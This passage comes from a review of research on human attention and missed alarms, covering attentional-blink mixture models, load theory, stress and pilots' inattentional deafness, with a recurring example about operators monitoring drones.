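Researchers disagree about whether training could remove the delay. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts the view that the bottleneck is built into the mind with the view that people choose to handle tasks one at a time. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that hundreds of studies have attributed the delay to choosing a response without explaining why that stage overloads more easily than the others. Without that explanation, it is hard to predict which operators or tasks would escape the delay.

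### Lost entirely or seen less clearly

When someone misses the second target, they may have no information about it at all or a blurred impression of it. To tell the two apart, researchers ask people to reproduce an angle, or a colour on a colour wheel, and measure how far off each answer is. Asking which letter appeared can't distinguish them, because both produce wrong answers.

A mixture model then treats the errors as coming from two kinds of trial. On a proportion g of trials the person has no information and guesses, so the answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the wheel. On the rest, the answer falls in a bell curve around the true colour, with standard deviation σ:

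probability of error e = (1 − g) × bell curve(e, σ) + g × 1/360.

If the blink removes the item entirely on some trials, g should rise. If it blurs the item, σ should rise.

For example, if σ is 20 degrees and the person guesses on 40% of trials, just under 60% of answers fall within 30 degrees of the true colour and 20% are more than 90 degrees off. A person who never guesses but has a σ of 37 degrees also gets just under 60% of answers within 30 degrees, but the large errors distinguish the two cases, because only about 1% of this person's answers are more than 90 degrees off.

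Asplund and colleagues (2014), in *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception*, applied this method to a stream of coloured circles that contained two squares. In the first experiment, 28 people reported the second square's colour on a wheel and then said whether the first square had been black or white. When the second square followed soon after the first, people guessed its colour more often, but their other answers were as precise as when the gap was longer. The researchers concluded that awareness is all-or-none. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, had earlier found evidence for the same view. They let people rate the visibility of words on a continuous scale, but people used it as if it had only two values. During the blink, people either identified a word as well as they did outside it or did not detect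 it.

Later experiments found both gradual and all-or-none loss. In *Conscious perception can be both graded and discrete*, Sy, Miao and colleagues (2021) showed people noisy striped patterns and asked for the angle of the second one. The blink made answers less precise when people had to judge the angle of both targets, and made people guess more often when they had to switch between different features of two visually distinct targets. Sy and colleagues concluded that information fades gradually when the targets compete in perception and disappears entirely when they compete at a later, central stage. In *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink*, Karabay, Wilhelm and colleagues (2022) also combined continuous reports with mixture models in a series of experiments, and found that whether the loss was gradual or all-or-none depended on the stimuli.

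The mixture model itself may be wrong. Cohen, Keefe and Brady (2023), in *Perceptual awareness occurs along a graded continuum*, reanalysed the data from Asplund and Sy with a model that has no separate guessing state. In this model, seeing purple makes purple feel much more familiar, blue somewhat more and yellow hardly at all. Random noise then changes the familiarity of every colour, and the person reports whichever colour feels most familiar. When the boost from seeing the colour is weak, noise often makes a very different colour feel most familiar, so the report looks like a guess even though the person has some information. Only d′, the strength of the boost relative to the noise, varies between conditions. In the Asplund data, d′ was 1.41 when the second target came two positions after the first and 1.91 when it came eight positions after.

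This simpler model fitted better for 27 of the 28 people in the Asplund experiment and, with an added allowance for mixing up the targets, for 9 of 12 in the Sy experiment. It also fitted better in three other kinds of experiment, including a new one in which Cohen and colleagues flashed a striped pattern for 17 milliseconds and covered it shortly afterwards. Over all five data sets, it fitted better for 70 of 79 people. Across the 24 conditions that used angles, guessing and imprecision rose together along almost a single curve. If guessing and imprecision were separate processes, some condition should have changed one without the other.

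*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory* analyzes the Asplund result and finds that the estimated σ was close to its theoretical maximum even when the targets were far apart. Because σ had almost no room to rise, a weaker signal could show up only as more guessing.

Together these two reanalyses seriously weaken the evidence from mixture models for all-or-none loss, but they do not settle what people experience. Cohen and colleagues accept that awareness could be all-or-none while the information that guides a response varies in strength. For example, someone could be sure they saw something but have only a vague idea of its angle. The information matters more for an operator, because even a vague impression that something changed near drone 2 may prompt them to look.

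In the Sy data, people also sometimes gave the first target's angle as the second's, an error that neither account of loss describes. Cohen and colleagues estimate that, when people had to report both angles, this happened on 26% of trials if the second target came two positions after the first, 6% at four positions, and under 1% at nine. An operator who gets two alerts in quick succession might likewise remember both drones and both faults but pair them wrongly.

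None of these experiments shows how people divide attention between two things at the same moment. A weak impression of the second target could come from dividing attention between the two targets, or from attending only to the first for slightly too long.

### Graded weights and a small memory store

Claus Bundesen's theory of visual attention combines graded allocation with all-or-none selection. Objects in view race to enter a short-term visual store, which usually holds three or four of them. The more attention an object gets, the faster it is processed, but it either enters the store or doesn't.

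*Dissociable Catecholaminergic Modulation of Visual Attention* gives the full rate equation. The rate at which the viewer classifies object x as belonging to category i is

v(x, i) = η(x, i) × βᵢ × wₓ / Σ w_z,

where η is the strength of the sensory evidence, β the viewer's readiness to use that category, and w the object's attentional weight, which the equation divides by the weights of everything in view. For drone 3's battery and the category "low", η is how clearly the reading looks low and β is how ready the operator is to call any reading low. The weight depends on how relevant the object's features are to the task. The alert "battery" should therefore raise the weights of all four batteries. A warning that many readings are about to fall should instead raise β, which speeds up correct reports but also makes false ones more likely.

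A simpler version, which *Don't words come easy?* uses, adds up the rates for each object. If C is the viewer's total processing speed,

vₓ = C × wₓ / Σ w_z,

and while the store has room, the chance that x has entered it by time t is

p = 1 − e^(−vₓ(t − t₀)),

where t₀ is the shortest exposure from which the viewer can take in anything.

Suppose the operator gives the four batteries the weights from the earlier example, 0.6 for drone 3, 0.2 for drone 2 and 0.1 for each of the others, and can process 40 objects per second. With 50 milliseconds of viewing beyond t₀, drone 3's battery has a 70% chance of entering the store, drone 2's has a 33% chance, and each of the others has an 18% chance. With 500 milliseconds, drone 3's battery is almost certain to enter, drone 2's has a 98% chance, and each of the others has an 86% chance. Unequal weights therefore make little difference when the operator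 has enough time and the store has four free places.

They matter more when the store is nearly full. The table below gives the chances for different numbers of free places when the operator has as much time as they need.

| Free places in the store | Drone 3 enters | Drone 2 enters | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 54% | 45% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 82% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

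*Calculated from the race model for weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, assuming that no item leaves the store.*

With one free place in memory, the theory gives the same odds as the random single choice model described earlier, while with four it predicts that the operator can take in everything. The same person could therefore appear to take in items one at a time or several at once, depending on what else is in memory.

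This suggests one way that cognitive load could leave room for only one item. If an operator is memorising the positions of three aircraft, those might fill three of the four places. Chance would still decide which item got the last place, so drone 2 would get it a fifth of the time, and the operator would not become a strict winner-take-all listener who always goes to drone 3. A list of spoken figures might not take up any of the visual store, since many psychologists think that verbal and visual material occupy separate stores.

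*Selective visual processing across competition episodes* also notes that the theory describes only what happens within a single fixation of the eyes. It would apply to the example only if the four battery readings were close enough together to read at one glance, and they may not be if they are spread across a screen.

According to the biased competition account of attention, signals from different objects compete in the visual cortex, and goals and conspicuous features favour some signals over others. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* links this to Bundesen's division by the sum of the weights. Normalisation models similarly divide each nerve cell's input by the combined activity of its neighbours, so a stronger signal weakens the others without silencing them. Other models add feedback loops that amplify one signal until it blocks the rest. Since competition between neurons is compatible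 with either graded or winner-take-all allocation, designers can't tell from it which one to assume.

### How well load theory holds up

Load theory, introduced in the opening section, predicts that perceptual load reduces distraction and working memory load increases it. Many experiments support the first prediction. *Harnessing the wandering mind* reports that this prediction has held whether researchers added items or made the judgement more complex, and for several measures of distraction.

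But Snowden and Gray (2025), in *Reduction in distraction due to perceptual load*, failed to reproduce it in six online experiments with 185 people, mostly students. Participants had to find a Z or an N in a ring of letters and press the matching key. In the basic version, the ring contained the target and three other letters. These were all O's under low load, and letters easily confused with the targets, such as K, M and W, under high load. Participants also had to ignore a letter in the centre or outside the ring, which could be the same as the target or the other possible target. If they processed this letter, they should have been slower and less accurate when it conflicted with the target.

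| Position of the irrelevant letter | Display | People analysed | Cost of conflict, low load | Cost of conflict, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Until response | 36 | 197 ms | 202 ms |
| Centre | 200 ms | 32 | 208 ms | 161 ms |
| Centre | Larger ring, until response | 34 | 221 ms | 175 ms |
| Outside the ring | Until response | 24 | 58 ms | 72 ms |
| Outside the ring | 200 ms | 18 | 60 ms | 95 ms |
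| Outside the ring | Larger ring, until response | 32 | 15 ms | 47 ms |

*Cost of a conflicting letter compared with a matching one. The score divides response time by the proportion of correct answers.*

High load clearly made the main task harder. In the first experiment, responses without a distractor took 791 milliseconds instead of 613. But high load did not significantly reduce interference from a conflicting letter in any of the six experiments. When the letter was outside the ring, where most earlier studies had put it, interference was slightly greater under high load. These results count strongly against the idea that high load abolishes distraction in this task. They are weaker evidence against a small reduction, because interference fell by roughly a fifth in two of the experiments with a central letter, though this could be due to chance. Participants also used their own screens,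 so display size varied.

Letters in the centre may be unusually hard to ignore. Beck and Lavie found in 2005 that central letters still interfered under high load, though less than under low load. A defender of load theory could make this point, but it doesn't apply to the three experiments with the letter outside the ring.

The difference may lie in how researchers order the trials. Snowden and Gray mixed easy and hard trials at random, while many earlier studies ran them in separate blocks. Theeuwes and co-workers had compared the two methods and found that high load removed distraction only when the trials were blocked. When they were mixed, distraction on a hard trial was smaller if the previous trial had also been hard. People may therefore narrow their attention over a run of hard trials, rather than as soon as a display becomes crowded. If this applies to monitoring, an operator twenty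 minutes into a busy period might be harder to interrupt than one whose screen has just filled up.

The experiments in *Attentional Capture From Inside vs. Outside the Attentional Focus* found that load had no significant effect on interference from irrelevant distractors, but that task-relevant distractors interfered more under high load. The paper acknowledges that the irrelevant distractors may not have been conspicuous enough to interfere much.

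The prediction about working memory also has exceptions. *Auditory selective attention under working memory load* cites work by Kim and co-workers in which memory load did harm when it used the same kind of material as the attention task, but some combinations of load, target and distractor reduced distraction. Memorising a spoken list could therefore affect an operator differently from memorising positions on a map, even if both feel equally hard.

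These findings leave little support for the 2025 d-RSA paper's suggestion that high load makes attention winner-take-all. Even if load theory is right about perception, it predicts that people exclude irrelevant information. All 24 readings on the drone display are relevant, so excluding distractions would not make the operator choose one of them. Snowden and Gray consider the theory not yet ready for applied use.

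### Whether stress narrows attention

The idea that pressure narrows attention also comes from a 1959 review by the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* quotes his conclusion that strong emotion "acts consistently to reduce the range of cues that an organism uses". Using fewer cues can help with a task that needs only a few, because people ignore the irrelevant ones, but it hurts performance on a task that needs many, such as monitoring four drones.

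Later researchers tested the idea with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. In several studies, the word interfered less when people were under stress, as if they had shut it out. *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress* describes another explanation, which is that stressed people may simply settle for less certainty and answer before the word has had time to interfere.

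The cause of narrowing is also uncertain. Most accounts attribute it to arousal, but Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, point out that Easterbrook described the cause as a drive to withdraw. *Myths of trauma memory* adds that a shocking event may attract attention and cause emotion separately, so the emotion need not cause the narrowing. It also finds considerable support for the idea that people remember the centre of an emotional event better than its edges.

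A frightened operator might plausibly treat the current emergency as central and a warning about another drone as peripheral. But using fewer cues doesn't mean using only one, and the Stroop task doesn't measure how many of several relevant readings a person takes in. Stress and memory load may also have opposite effects on distraction, with stress reducing it and memory load increasing it. An operator in an emergency is often under both, so neither line of research predicts what they will do.

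### Warnings that last for seconds

Most of these experiments give people only one brief view of each item, but an operator usually has time for several looks. Results from flashed letters therefore describe what a person takes in from a single look and don't cover how the person spends the next two seconds.

An experiment on tracking colours comes closer to continuous monitoring. In *Serial attentional resource allocation during parallel feature value tracking*, 18 people followed two streams of changing colour at once and then reported the colour of each. They were almost twice as precise for one stream as for the other. Simulations with equal precision for both streams produced a gap that large less than 5% of the time. In a second experiment, 16 people followed both streams but reported only one per trial. The imbalance remained, so having to give one answer before the other cannot be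 its only cause.

This is evidence against an even split of attention and against strict winner-take-all attention, since people still knew something about the weaker stream. But it doesn't distinguish unequal sharing from rapid switching. A person who switches back and forth would have a current reading of one colour and a slightly old reading of the other, and so would also give one precise answer and one poor one.

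Leaving a warning on for longer does not guarantee that anyone notices it. People who are busy counting or detecting one kind of object can miss something else, even if it stays at the centre of their gaze for a long time. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* offers a possible explanation from a computer model of the brain, in which activity already under way, including thoughts unrelated to the task, can block a new signal. If the model is right, an operator who is thinking about something else could miss a highlight that stays on for ten seconds, even though half a second would be enough to get past the attentional blink.

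## Simulator experiments on load and missed alarms

Experiments with flashed letters leave out most of an operator's job. In flight simulators, researchers have had people handle landings, engine fires and other aircraft, and counted the alarms they missed. The share missed ranges from none to more than two thirds. It rises when the main task gets harder, but it also depends on whether people expect the alarm and how easily they can tell it from other sounds. In most of these studies an alarm has only one meaning, so the results cover hearing and responding to an alarm, but not working out which drone a short message refers to.

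### Pilots who did not hear the landing-gear alarm

In *Missing critical auditory alarms in aeronautics*, Labedan, Menant and colleagues had 14 pilots land in a flight simulator. During one landing, a landing-gear alarm sounded while the pilots were dealing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Afterwards, eight of the 14 did not report the alarm. Seven of those eight had also failed to respond correctly by breaking off the landing and climbing away.

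*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), a larger experiment by the same laboratory, added a comparison between landings with and without windshear. Each of 28 private and recreational pilots made one landing of each kind, and the alarm sounded both times. All of them noticed it without windshear. With windshear, 11 (39%) did not report the alarm or respond appropriately. With so few pilots, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. The two studies may share participants, so it would be wrong to add their results together.

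The order of the landings seems to have mattered a great deal. Of the 11 pilots who missed the alarm, only three had flown the calm landing first. The other eight flew into the windshear without having heard the alarm before. The 2014 paper treats this as a case for training pilots on past incidents. A simpler possibility is that pilots who had just heard one alarm were listening for another. Macdonald and Lavie had the same difficulty in the laboratory, where they could make people miss an unexpected sound only once.

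These studies come closest to a real emergency, but they give one observation per pilot and rely partly on what pilots say afterwards. A pilot who never heard the alarm and one who heard it but forgot will both say they didn't hear it.

### Hundreds of tones instead of one surprise

Researchers who want to record brain responses need dozens of missed alarms from each person. They therefore play a long series of sounds and ask the person to press a button only for a rarer target sound, which stands in for the alarm.

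In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015) analysed data from 15 male undergraduates at a French aerospace institute. The students watched clips of a cockpit instrument, each 2 to 4.5 seconds long, and then had two seconds to decide whether the plane could land. On easy trials they only had to check that two moving cursors had stopped near the centre of their scales. On hard trials the heading, magnetic correction and wind differed from their normal values, and the further these values were from normal, the closer to the centre the cursors had to be.

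One tone played during each clip, and one in five was the alarm, which was at 1,950 Hz instead of 1,900, less than half a semitone higher. The students missed 3.0% of the alarms when they could ignore the landing task, 21.7% on easy trials and 31.9% on hard ones. Their average response times were 0.53, 1.05 and 1.17 seconds, respectively, though the difference in response time between easy and hard trials could be due to chance.

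Giraudet and colleagues point out that the fair comparison is between easy and hard trials. In both, the students had to answer the landing question before they could report the alarm, which they did not have to do when they heard the tones alone. Because of this rule, students may have heard some of the "missed" alarms but forgotten them or run out of time to report them.

Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018), in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, ran a similar test in the air. Thirteen pilots, some of them students, flew a four-seat plane for about an hour. An instructor cut the throttle to simulate engine failures, sent them to a grass airstrip that was hard to spot, and had them fly low circuits. A short chirp played in their headsets every 2 to 5 seconds. The pilots had to press a button on the control stick when they heard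 a chirp whose pitch moved in the opposite direction from the rest, which was one in five.

The pilots caught 61.9% of these alarms, after 0.79 seconds on average, and pressed the button for only 1.2% of the other chirps. The best pilot caught 84% and the worst 35%. They tended to miss alarms while manoeuvring. The plane was banking more steeply around missed alarms than around caught ones, and was descending at an average of 98 feet per minute rather than climbing at 86. The pilots' estimates of their own detection rates were off by 13 percentage points on average, and in one case by 41.

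The 38% miss rate is probably higher than the rate for pilots in general. Callan and colleagues excluded five other people, for reasons that included missing too few alarms to analyse. They also counted responses slower than two seconds as misses, although this affected only three or four alarms per pilot.

Two studies used a motion flight simulator. In *Auditory alarm misperception in the cockpit* (Dehais, Roy and colleagues, 2016), one pilot with 50 hours of flying experience flew three eight-minute flights with 70 alarms in each. He missed none with the autopilot on, 37% during a night landing, and 54% when he had to land with an engine on fire, smoke in the cabin and no visibility (the last two figures are 38% and 58% in the results section). He rated the last flight as both the most demanding and the most stressful, so either the demands or the stress could have caused the misses. In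 *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots missed 57.7% of the alarms in the more difficult of two flights.

| Study | People and setting | Alarm task alone | Easier main task | Harder main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraudet and colleagues | 15 students, landing decisions on a screen | 3.0% | 21.7% | 31.9% |
| Dehais and colleagues | 1 pilot, moving simulator | 0% | 37% | 54% |
| *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* | 13 pilots, moving simulator | | | 57.7% |
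| Callan and colleagues | 13 pilots, real flight | | | 38.1% |

*Share of alarms missed. Empty cells mark conditions without a comparable figure.*

These percentages do not reliably predict how many alarms pilots would miss in a working cockpit. Real alarms are usually much easier to tell apart than two tones half a semitone apart, which should make them harder to miss. But participants knew that alarms were coming, often two or three a minute, while an operator may go weeks without hearing one, which could make real alarms easier to miss. The increase in missed alarms with difficulty within each study is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

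### How early the sound is lost

Electrodes on the scalp can help show when the brain's response to an alarm weakens. Averaging the recordings over many presentations of the same sound cancels out unrelated activity and leaves the response to the sound, called an event-related potential. The N100 is a negative wave that occurs about 100 milliseconds after the sound and reflects early processing in the auditory cortex. The P300 is a positive wave, usually between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the sound, that appears when people detect a rare target they are listening for.

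Giraudet and colleagues found that the P300 shrank as load increased, while the N100 did not change measurably. At the electrode where the P300 was strongest, the average response to the alarm fell from 6.1 microvolts with the tones alone to 1.6 on easy landing trials and −0.8 on hard ones. They concluded that load had not affected the early stage of hearing but had affected the later stage at which people direct their attention.

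These averages include the alarms that students missed, so part of the fall could come from students missing more alarms. A rough calculation suggests that the extra misses don't explain all of it. If every alarm the students caught had produced a full response, and every missed alarm none, the average would have fallen only to about 4.9 microvolts on easy trials and 4.3 on hard ones. The load therefore seems to have weakened the response even to alarms that the students reported, unless brain activity from the landing task distorted the averages.

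Other studies place the loss earlier. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, both the N100 and the P300 were smaller for missed alarms than for those the pilots caught. Callan and colleagues also found a weaker early response to missed alarms in flight. The timing of the pilots' brain waves between about 120 and 230 milliseconds after the sound was less consistent across missed alarms than across caught ones. For the single pilot in the 2016 study, the N100 shrank as the flights got harder, but the researchers found no difference between the alarms he caught and those he missed.

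Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Giraudet and colleagues compared levels of load and averaged caught and missed alarms together, so a weak early response to a third of the alarms might hardly change the average. They also suggest that the results differ because their hard trials added rules to apply rather than more detail to look at. A pilot searching for a grass airstrip has to apply rules and look at detail.

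*Neural signature of inattentional deafness* scanned people's brains while they flew a simulated air race and listened for alarms, to look for the source of missed alarms. When people missed an alarm, two regions at the front of the brain were more active than when they caught one, and one of these regions had a weaker influence on the areas that process sound. The same regions were active when people flew badly and missed gates. The paper interprets this as an attentional bottleneck, in line with the response-selection bottleneck described in the previous section. However, this kind of scan shows which regions are active together and cannot establish that one of them shut out the sound.

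Some researchers suspect that vision suppresses hearing more directly. Before the flights in *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, the pilots took tests of working memory and of how strongly vision dominates their hearing. Only the vision score predicted how many alarms they missed in the difficult flight. With 13 pilots and several measures, that could easily be a coincidence. Vision also can't be the only cause, because people can miss sounds while listening. The Conversation's *Why pilots don't always hear alarms* describes people who listened to Strauss's *Also sprach Zarathustra* and didn't notice an electric guitar solo in the middle.

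### Thinking without looking or steering

Flying involves looking, moving and thinking, so the cockpit studies can't show whether thinking alone makes people less responsive to sound. A group at Utrecht University has tried to test this by measuring the frontal P3, a brain response related to the P300. It occurs when people hear something unexpected, such as a barking dog, even if they don't have to respond. Earlier work found that a small frontal P3 predicts later failures to detect a signal, so the group uses it to measure how responsive a person is to new sounds.

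In *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving* (van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues, 2018), 18 licensed drivers aged 20 to 25 sat at a simple driving simulator with their hands on the wheel. They looked at a still picture of the road, drove the car, or watched a recorded drive they believed was automated. Sounds played every 2.34 seconds, and one in ten was an unexpected noise. The frontal P3 was largest with the still picture, smaller during the recorded drive and smallest when people drove.

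The drivers in the automated car only had to watch, but their response to sound was weaker. This matters for cars that use a sound to ask the driver to take over, and presumably for anyone who supervises an automated system on a screen. However, the experiment measured brain responses to irrelevant noises, not missed takeover requests. Half of the drivers also had to press a button when they heard a particular tone. They showed a larger frontal P3 to the unexpected noises than the drivers who had nothing to respond to, so listening for one sound may make people more responsive to others.

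Janssen, Schutte and Kenemans (2024), in *Does level of cognitive load affect susceptibility?*, used a task without driving. People heard a noun and either just listened, repeated it aloud, or said a related verb, which takes more thought. An unexpected sound came as the noun ended or 200 milliseconds later. The frontal P3 shrank when people had to speak, but no more when they had to think of a verb than when they repeated the noun. Just listening did not reduce it. Janssen and colleagues conclude that the level of cognitive load had no effect.

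Sixteen people repeated nouns and another 16 thought of verbs, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. But it does show that having to speak can matter more than how hard one has to think. Van der Heiden's doctoral thesis from the same university, *Auditory alerts and driving*, reports that both automated driving and tasks meant to create cognitive load can reduce susceptibility to sound. The two findings are compatible if doing such a task reduces susceptibility but making the task harder reduces it only a little more.

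The kind of thinking people are doing also seems to affect how well they detect alarms. *The effect of working memory load on inattentional deafness during aeronautical decision-making* (2023) describes three experiments in which people made flying decisions while listening for an alarm. In the first two, they also had to keep something in memory. Their sensitivity to the alarm fell when they had to remember more positions or written words, but not when they had to remember more spoken words. In the third, people had to base their decisions on information from two or three steps earlier, and they were more sensitive to the alarm in the harder version.

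The last result fits load theory, which holds that a busy working memory is worse at shutting out distractions. The results for positions and written words contradict it. An operator memorising figures for a colleague might respond to alarms as usual if the figures were heard over the radio, but less well if they were read from a screen. One set of experiments is not enough to rely on for that, but it is a good reason not to assume that every demanding task dulls hearing.

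### Alarms that sound alike or come close together

Most of these experiments use one alarm sound and one ordinary sound, whereas a control room may have dozens. *Busy and confused?* varied both the number of tones and the difficulty of a simulated flying task for 60 participants, who had to respond to one target tone. With no flying task, they missed 0.5% of the targets with one tone, 1.1% with two and 24.4% with three. With three tones and the hardest flying task, they missed 68.6%.

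Workload in the usual sense cannot explain the jump from two tones to three, because people had nothing else to do. They presumably heard most of the targets but could not tell whether they were targets. In a real system, an operator may likewise mistake an alarm for a less serious one and dismiss it. The remedy would be fewer or more distinct sounds, and lightening the operator's other tasks would solve only part of the problem. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) covers a related remedy, alarms with a rough, harsh sound, which according to its title reduce missed alarms under high mental workload.

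Alarms in these studies also rarely overlap. Giraudet and colleagues allowed at most one alarm per clip, and the chirps in Callan's flights came at least two seconds apart. Their miss rates therefore apply to alarms that arrive one at a time, and operators could miss more in a burst. Klößner and colleagues base their warning about alarm floods on a 2024 study by Wan and Sarter of how well people detect and identify alarms in close succession.

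The single-alarm studies do give an idea of how long a response takes. A pilot in flight needed about 0.8 seconds to press a button in response to a chirp. In the traffic study described below, pilots took about nine seconds to respond to a possible collision, because they had to judge the path of another aircraft. If three such alerts arrived together and a pilot dealt with them one at a time at that pace, the last response would come after 27 seconds. Pilots spent some of those nine seconds flying the plane or letting the paths become clearer, so the last response could come sooner. As with the refractory period, a safe gap between alerts depends mainly on how long the decision takes.

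### Highlights and other visual warnings

Load makes people miss visual warnings too. In the experiment by Giraudet and colleagues, a coloured circle appeared for 150 milliseconds on one side of the instrument. It was usually green, and the students had to report it when it was red. They missed 12% of the red circles on easy trials and 25% on hard ones. This increase is about as large as the one for tones (from 22% to 32%), even though the red circles appeared on the screen they were watching. Visual interference with hearing therefore does not fully explain why they missed the tones.

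A highlight that stays on is harder to miss than a circle that vanishes, but it can take attention from other readings. Klößner and colleagues penalize highlights in their simulation partly for this reason, citing a 2025 study by Wu and Feit on dynamic highlights in monitoring tasks. They argue that highlighting the strong wind in their drone 3 example might have led the operator to miss the recovered rotor. They also cite HCEye, a 2024 study of highlighting and cognitive load by Das, Wu, Škrjanec and Feit, to support their point that how much attention people can give to monitoring depends on their current load.

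When the measure is where people look next, a highlight that draws looks to one reading must take them from others. Suppose it raises the chance that the operator looks next at that reading from 5% to 30%. The combined chance for all the others must then fall from 95% to 70%, and if the drop is proportional, each gets about a quarter fewer looks. Whether that does harm depends on which readings get fewer looks. A designer would want to know whether people stop looking at healthy rotors or at the next drone in trouble, and a simulation of gaze can predict that only as well as the gaze recordings it is based on allow.

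Using a voice instead of a light can also change how well people judge the events an alert warns about. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared a coloured border around a traffic display with a voice that said "conflict conflict". The border was bright enough for pilots to see without looking away from their main task, but in the first experiment they distinguished real conflicts from harmless traffic much better with the voice. In the second, the voice had almost no advantage in accuracy and seemed to disturb the pilots' flying.

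### Alarms that are sometimes wrong

Wickens and Colcombe were mainly interested in what happens when an alert makes mistakes. An alert with a low threshold catches most real problems but produces many false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more problems. Meyer had earlier distinguished two ways operators depend on such a system. Compliance means responding when the alert sounds, and false alarms should weaken it. Reliance means assuming all is well while the alert is silent, and missed problems should weaken it.

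In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, which simulated flying. In one corner of the screen, a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would pass within three miles of their own. An alert for these conflicts was right about 75% of the time in both experiments. In the first, it missed ten conflicts and gave ten false alarms in a run of 80 aircraft. In the second, it missed four and gave 16 false alarms. The researchers varied load by making the cursor stable or unstable, and tracking error nearly doubled when it was unstable.

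Pilots did better with the alert that gave more false alarms. Their tracking error was 11% lower, as one would expect if they spent less time checking the traffic for conflicts that the alert had missed. They were also much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic. Wickens and Colcombe measured this with d′, the measure of signal strength relative to noise from the previous section. They calculated it as

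d′ = z(share of real problems reported) − z(share of harmless events reported),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The pilots' d′ rose from 1.89 to 3.38. For someone with no bias towards either answer, that corresponds to an increase from 83% to 95% correct. The alert's own d′ was only slightly higher in the second experiment, and Wickens and Colcombe say they cannot fully explain such a large improvement. The two experiments also used different pilots, so some of it could be down to who took part.

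In this study, false alarms slowed pilots' responses by about a second, but only when tracking was easy. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a busy pilot has less time to check a doubtful alert and more reason to ignore it. One possible explanation is that hard tracking had already slowed the pilots' responses, so distrust of the alerts added little further delay. The improvement in tracking did not differ significantly between high and low load.

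The evidence that pilots distrusted the second alert is mixed. When Wickens and Colcombe separated the conflicts the alert had caught from those it had missed, pilots with the simple two-level alert appeared to comply more in the second experiment than in the first. Adding a "maybe" level to the alert did not help overall. In the first experiment, it sped up responses when tracking was easy but slowed them when tracking was hard, and it made tracking slightly worse.

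These results support a fairly low threshold, but not for every system. More than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so about 70% of alerts were true even in the second experiment. If only one aircraft in 100 were a real threat, about one in 50 alerts from the same system would be true. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the mild distrust in their study could become much worse under those conditions, which are more realistic for a fleet of drones with rare faults.

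### Narrowing, weaker detection or a choice

A busy operator could miss an alarm because attention has narrowed to one thing, because all signals register less well, or because the operator has chosen to concentrate on something more important. These three causes call for different remedies.

Giraudet and colleagues argue against a deliberate shift in priorities. If the students had become more reluctant to report alarms on hard trials, they should also have given fewer false reports, and they did not: the rate was 3.2% on easy trials and 3.8% on hard ones. From the average rates, the students' d′ for alarms fell from about 2.6 to 2.2, which looks like weaker detection. (The false reports include mistaken reports of the red circle, so this is only approximate.)

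That argument rules out a more cautious use of the button, but not a decision to listen less often. If the students had ignored 13% of the tones they would otherwise have attended to, their detection rate would have fallen from 78% to 68%, as it did. Their false reports would have fallen only from 3.2% to 2.8%, a change too small to notice among 15 people. The students could have listened less on hard trials even though these were mixed with easy ones, because the figures on the screen turned red at the start of a hard trial, at least half a second before the tone.

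The early brain responses are less decisive than they seem, for a similar reason. Dehais and colleagues argue that the response weakens too early, within a tenth of a second, for the pilot to have heard the alarm and consciously dismissed it. That is a good argument against dismissal after hearing the alarm, but a pilot could have decided beforehand to concentrate on the runway. Because the N100 grows when people pay attention to sounds, that pilot could show the same weak response as one who had no attention to spare.

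The 2023 experiments on working memory offer better evidence because they measured sensitivity under several kinds of load. Remembering positions lowered sensitivity, remembering spoken words did not, and making harder decisions raised it. Neither a tendency to ignore alarms whenever work gets hard nor a general shortage of capacity explains this pattern on its own, because each should have much the same effect under every kind of load. However, the different loads were tested in separate experiments.

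Choice clearly plays a part once people have had time to learn how reliable an alert is. Wickens and Colcombe found that changing the alert's mix of errors changed how well pilots flew, which suggests that the pilots had adjusted how much they checked for themselves. The two-landing experiment also shows that the same emergency can affect pilots quite differently depending on what they have just experienced. If windshear simply left pilots no capacity to hear the alarm, a calm landing beforehand should not have helped so much, unless it also made the second landing easier.

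None of these studies shows attention narrowing to a single item. Showing that would require several alarms at once and a record of which ones each person took in, but these studies mostly score one alarm at a time. In a listener model, missed alerts and narrowing would change the weights differently. Suppose an alert normally gives drone 3 a weight of 0.6 and drone 2 a weight of 0.2. If load makes the operator miss a third of all alerts, both weights should fall by a third, to about 0.4 and 0.13. Narrowing would instead move weight from drone 2 to drone 3. The simulator results give some support only to the proportional drop.

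An experiment could test whether pilots miss alarms because they put flying first or because they have no capacity left to notice them, by paying them more for catching alarms on some flights than on others. If they caught more alarms but flew worse when paid more, priorities would explain at least some of the misses, and training or clearer instructions could reduce them. If the extra money made no difference, the only remedies would be to lighten the load, change the alarm or delay it until the pilot is free.

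## An experiment with 114 people on short and full spoken alerts

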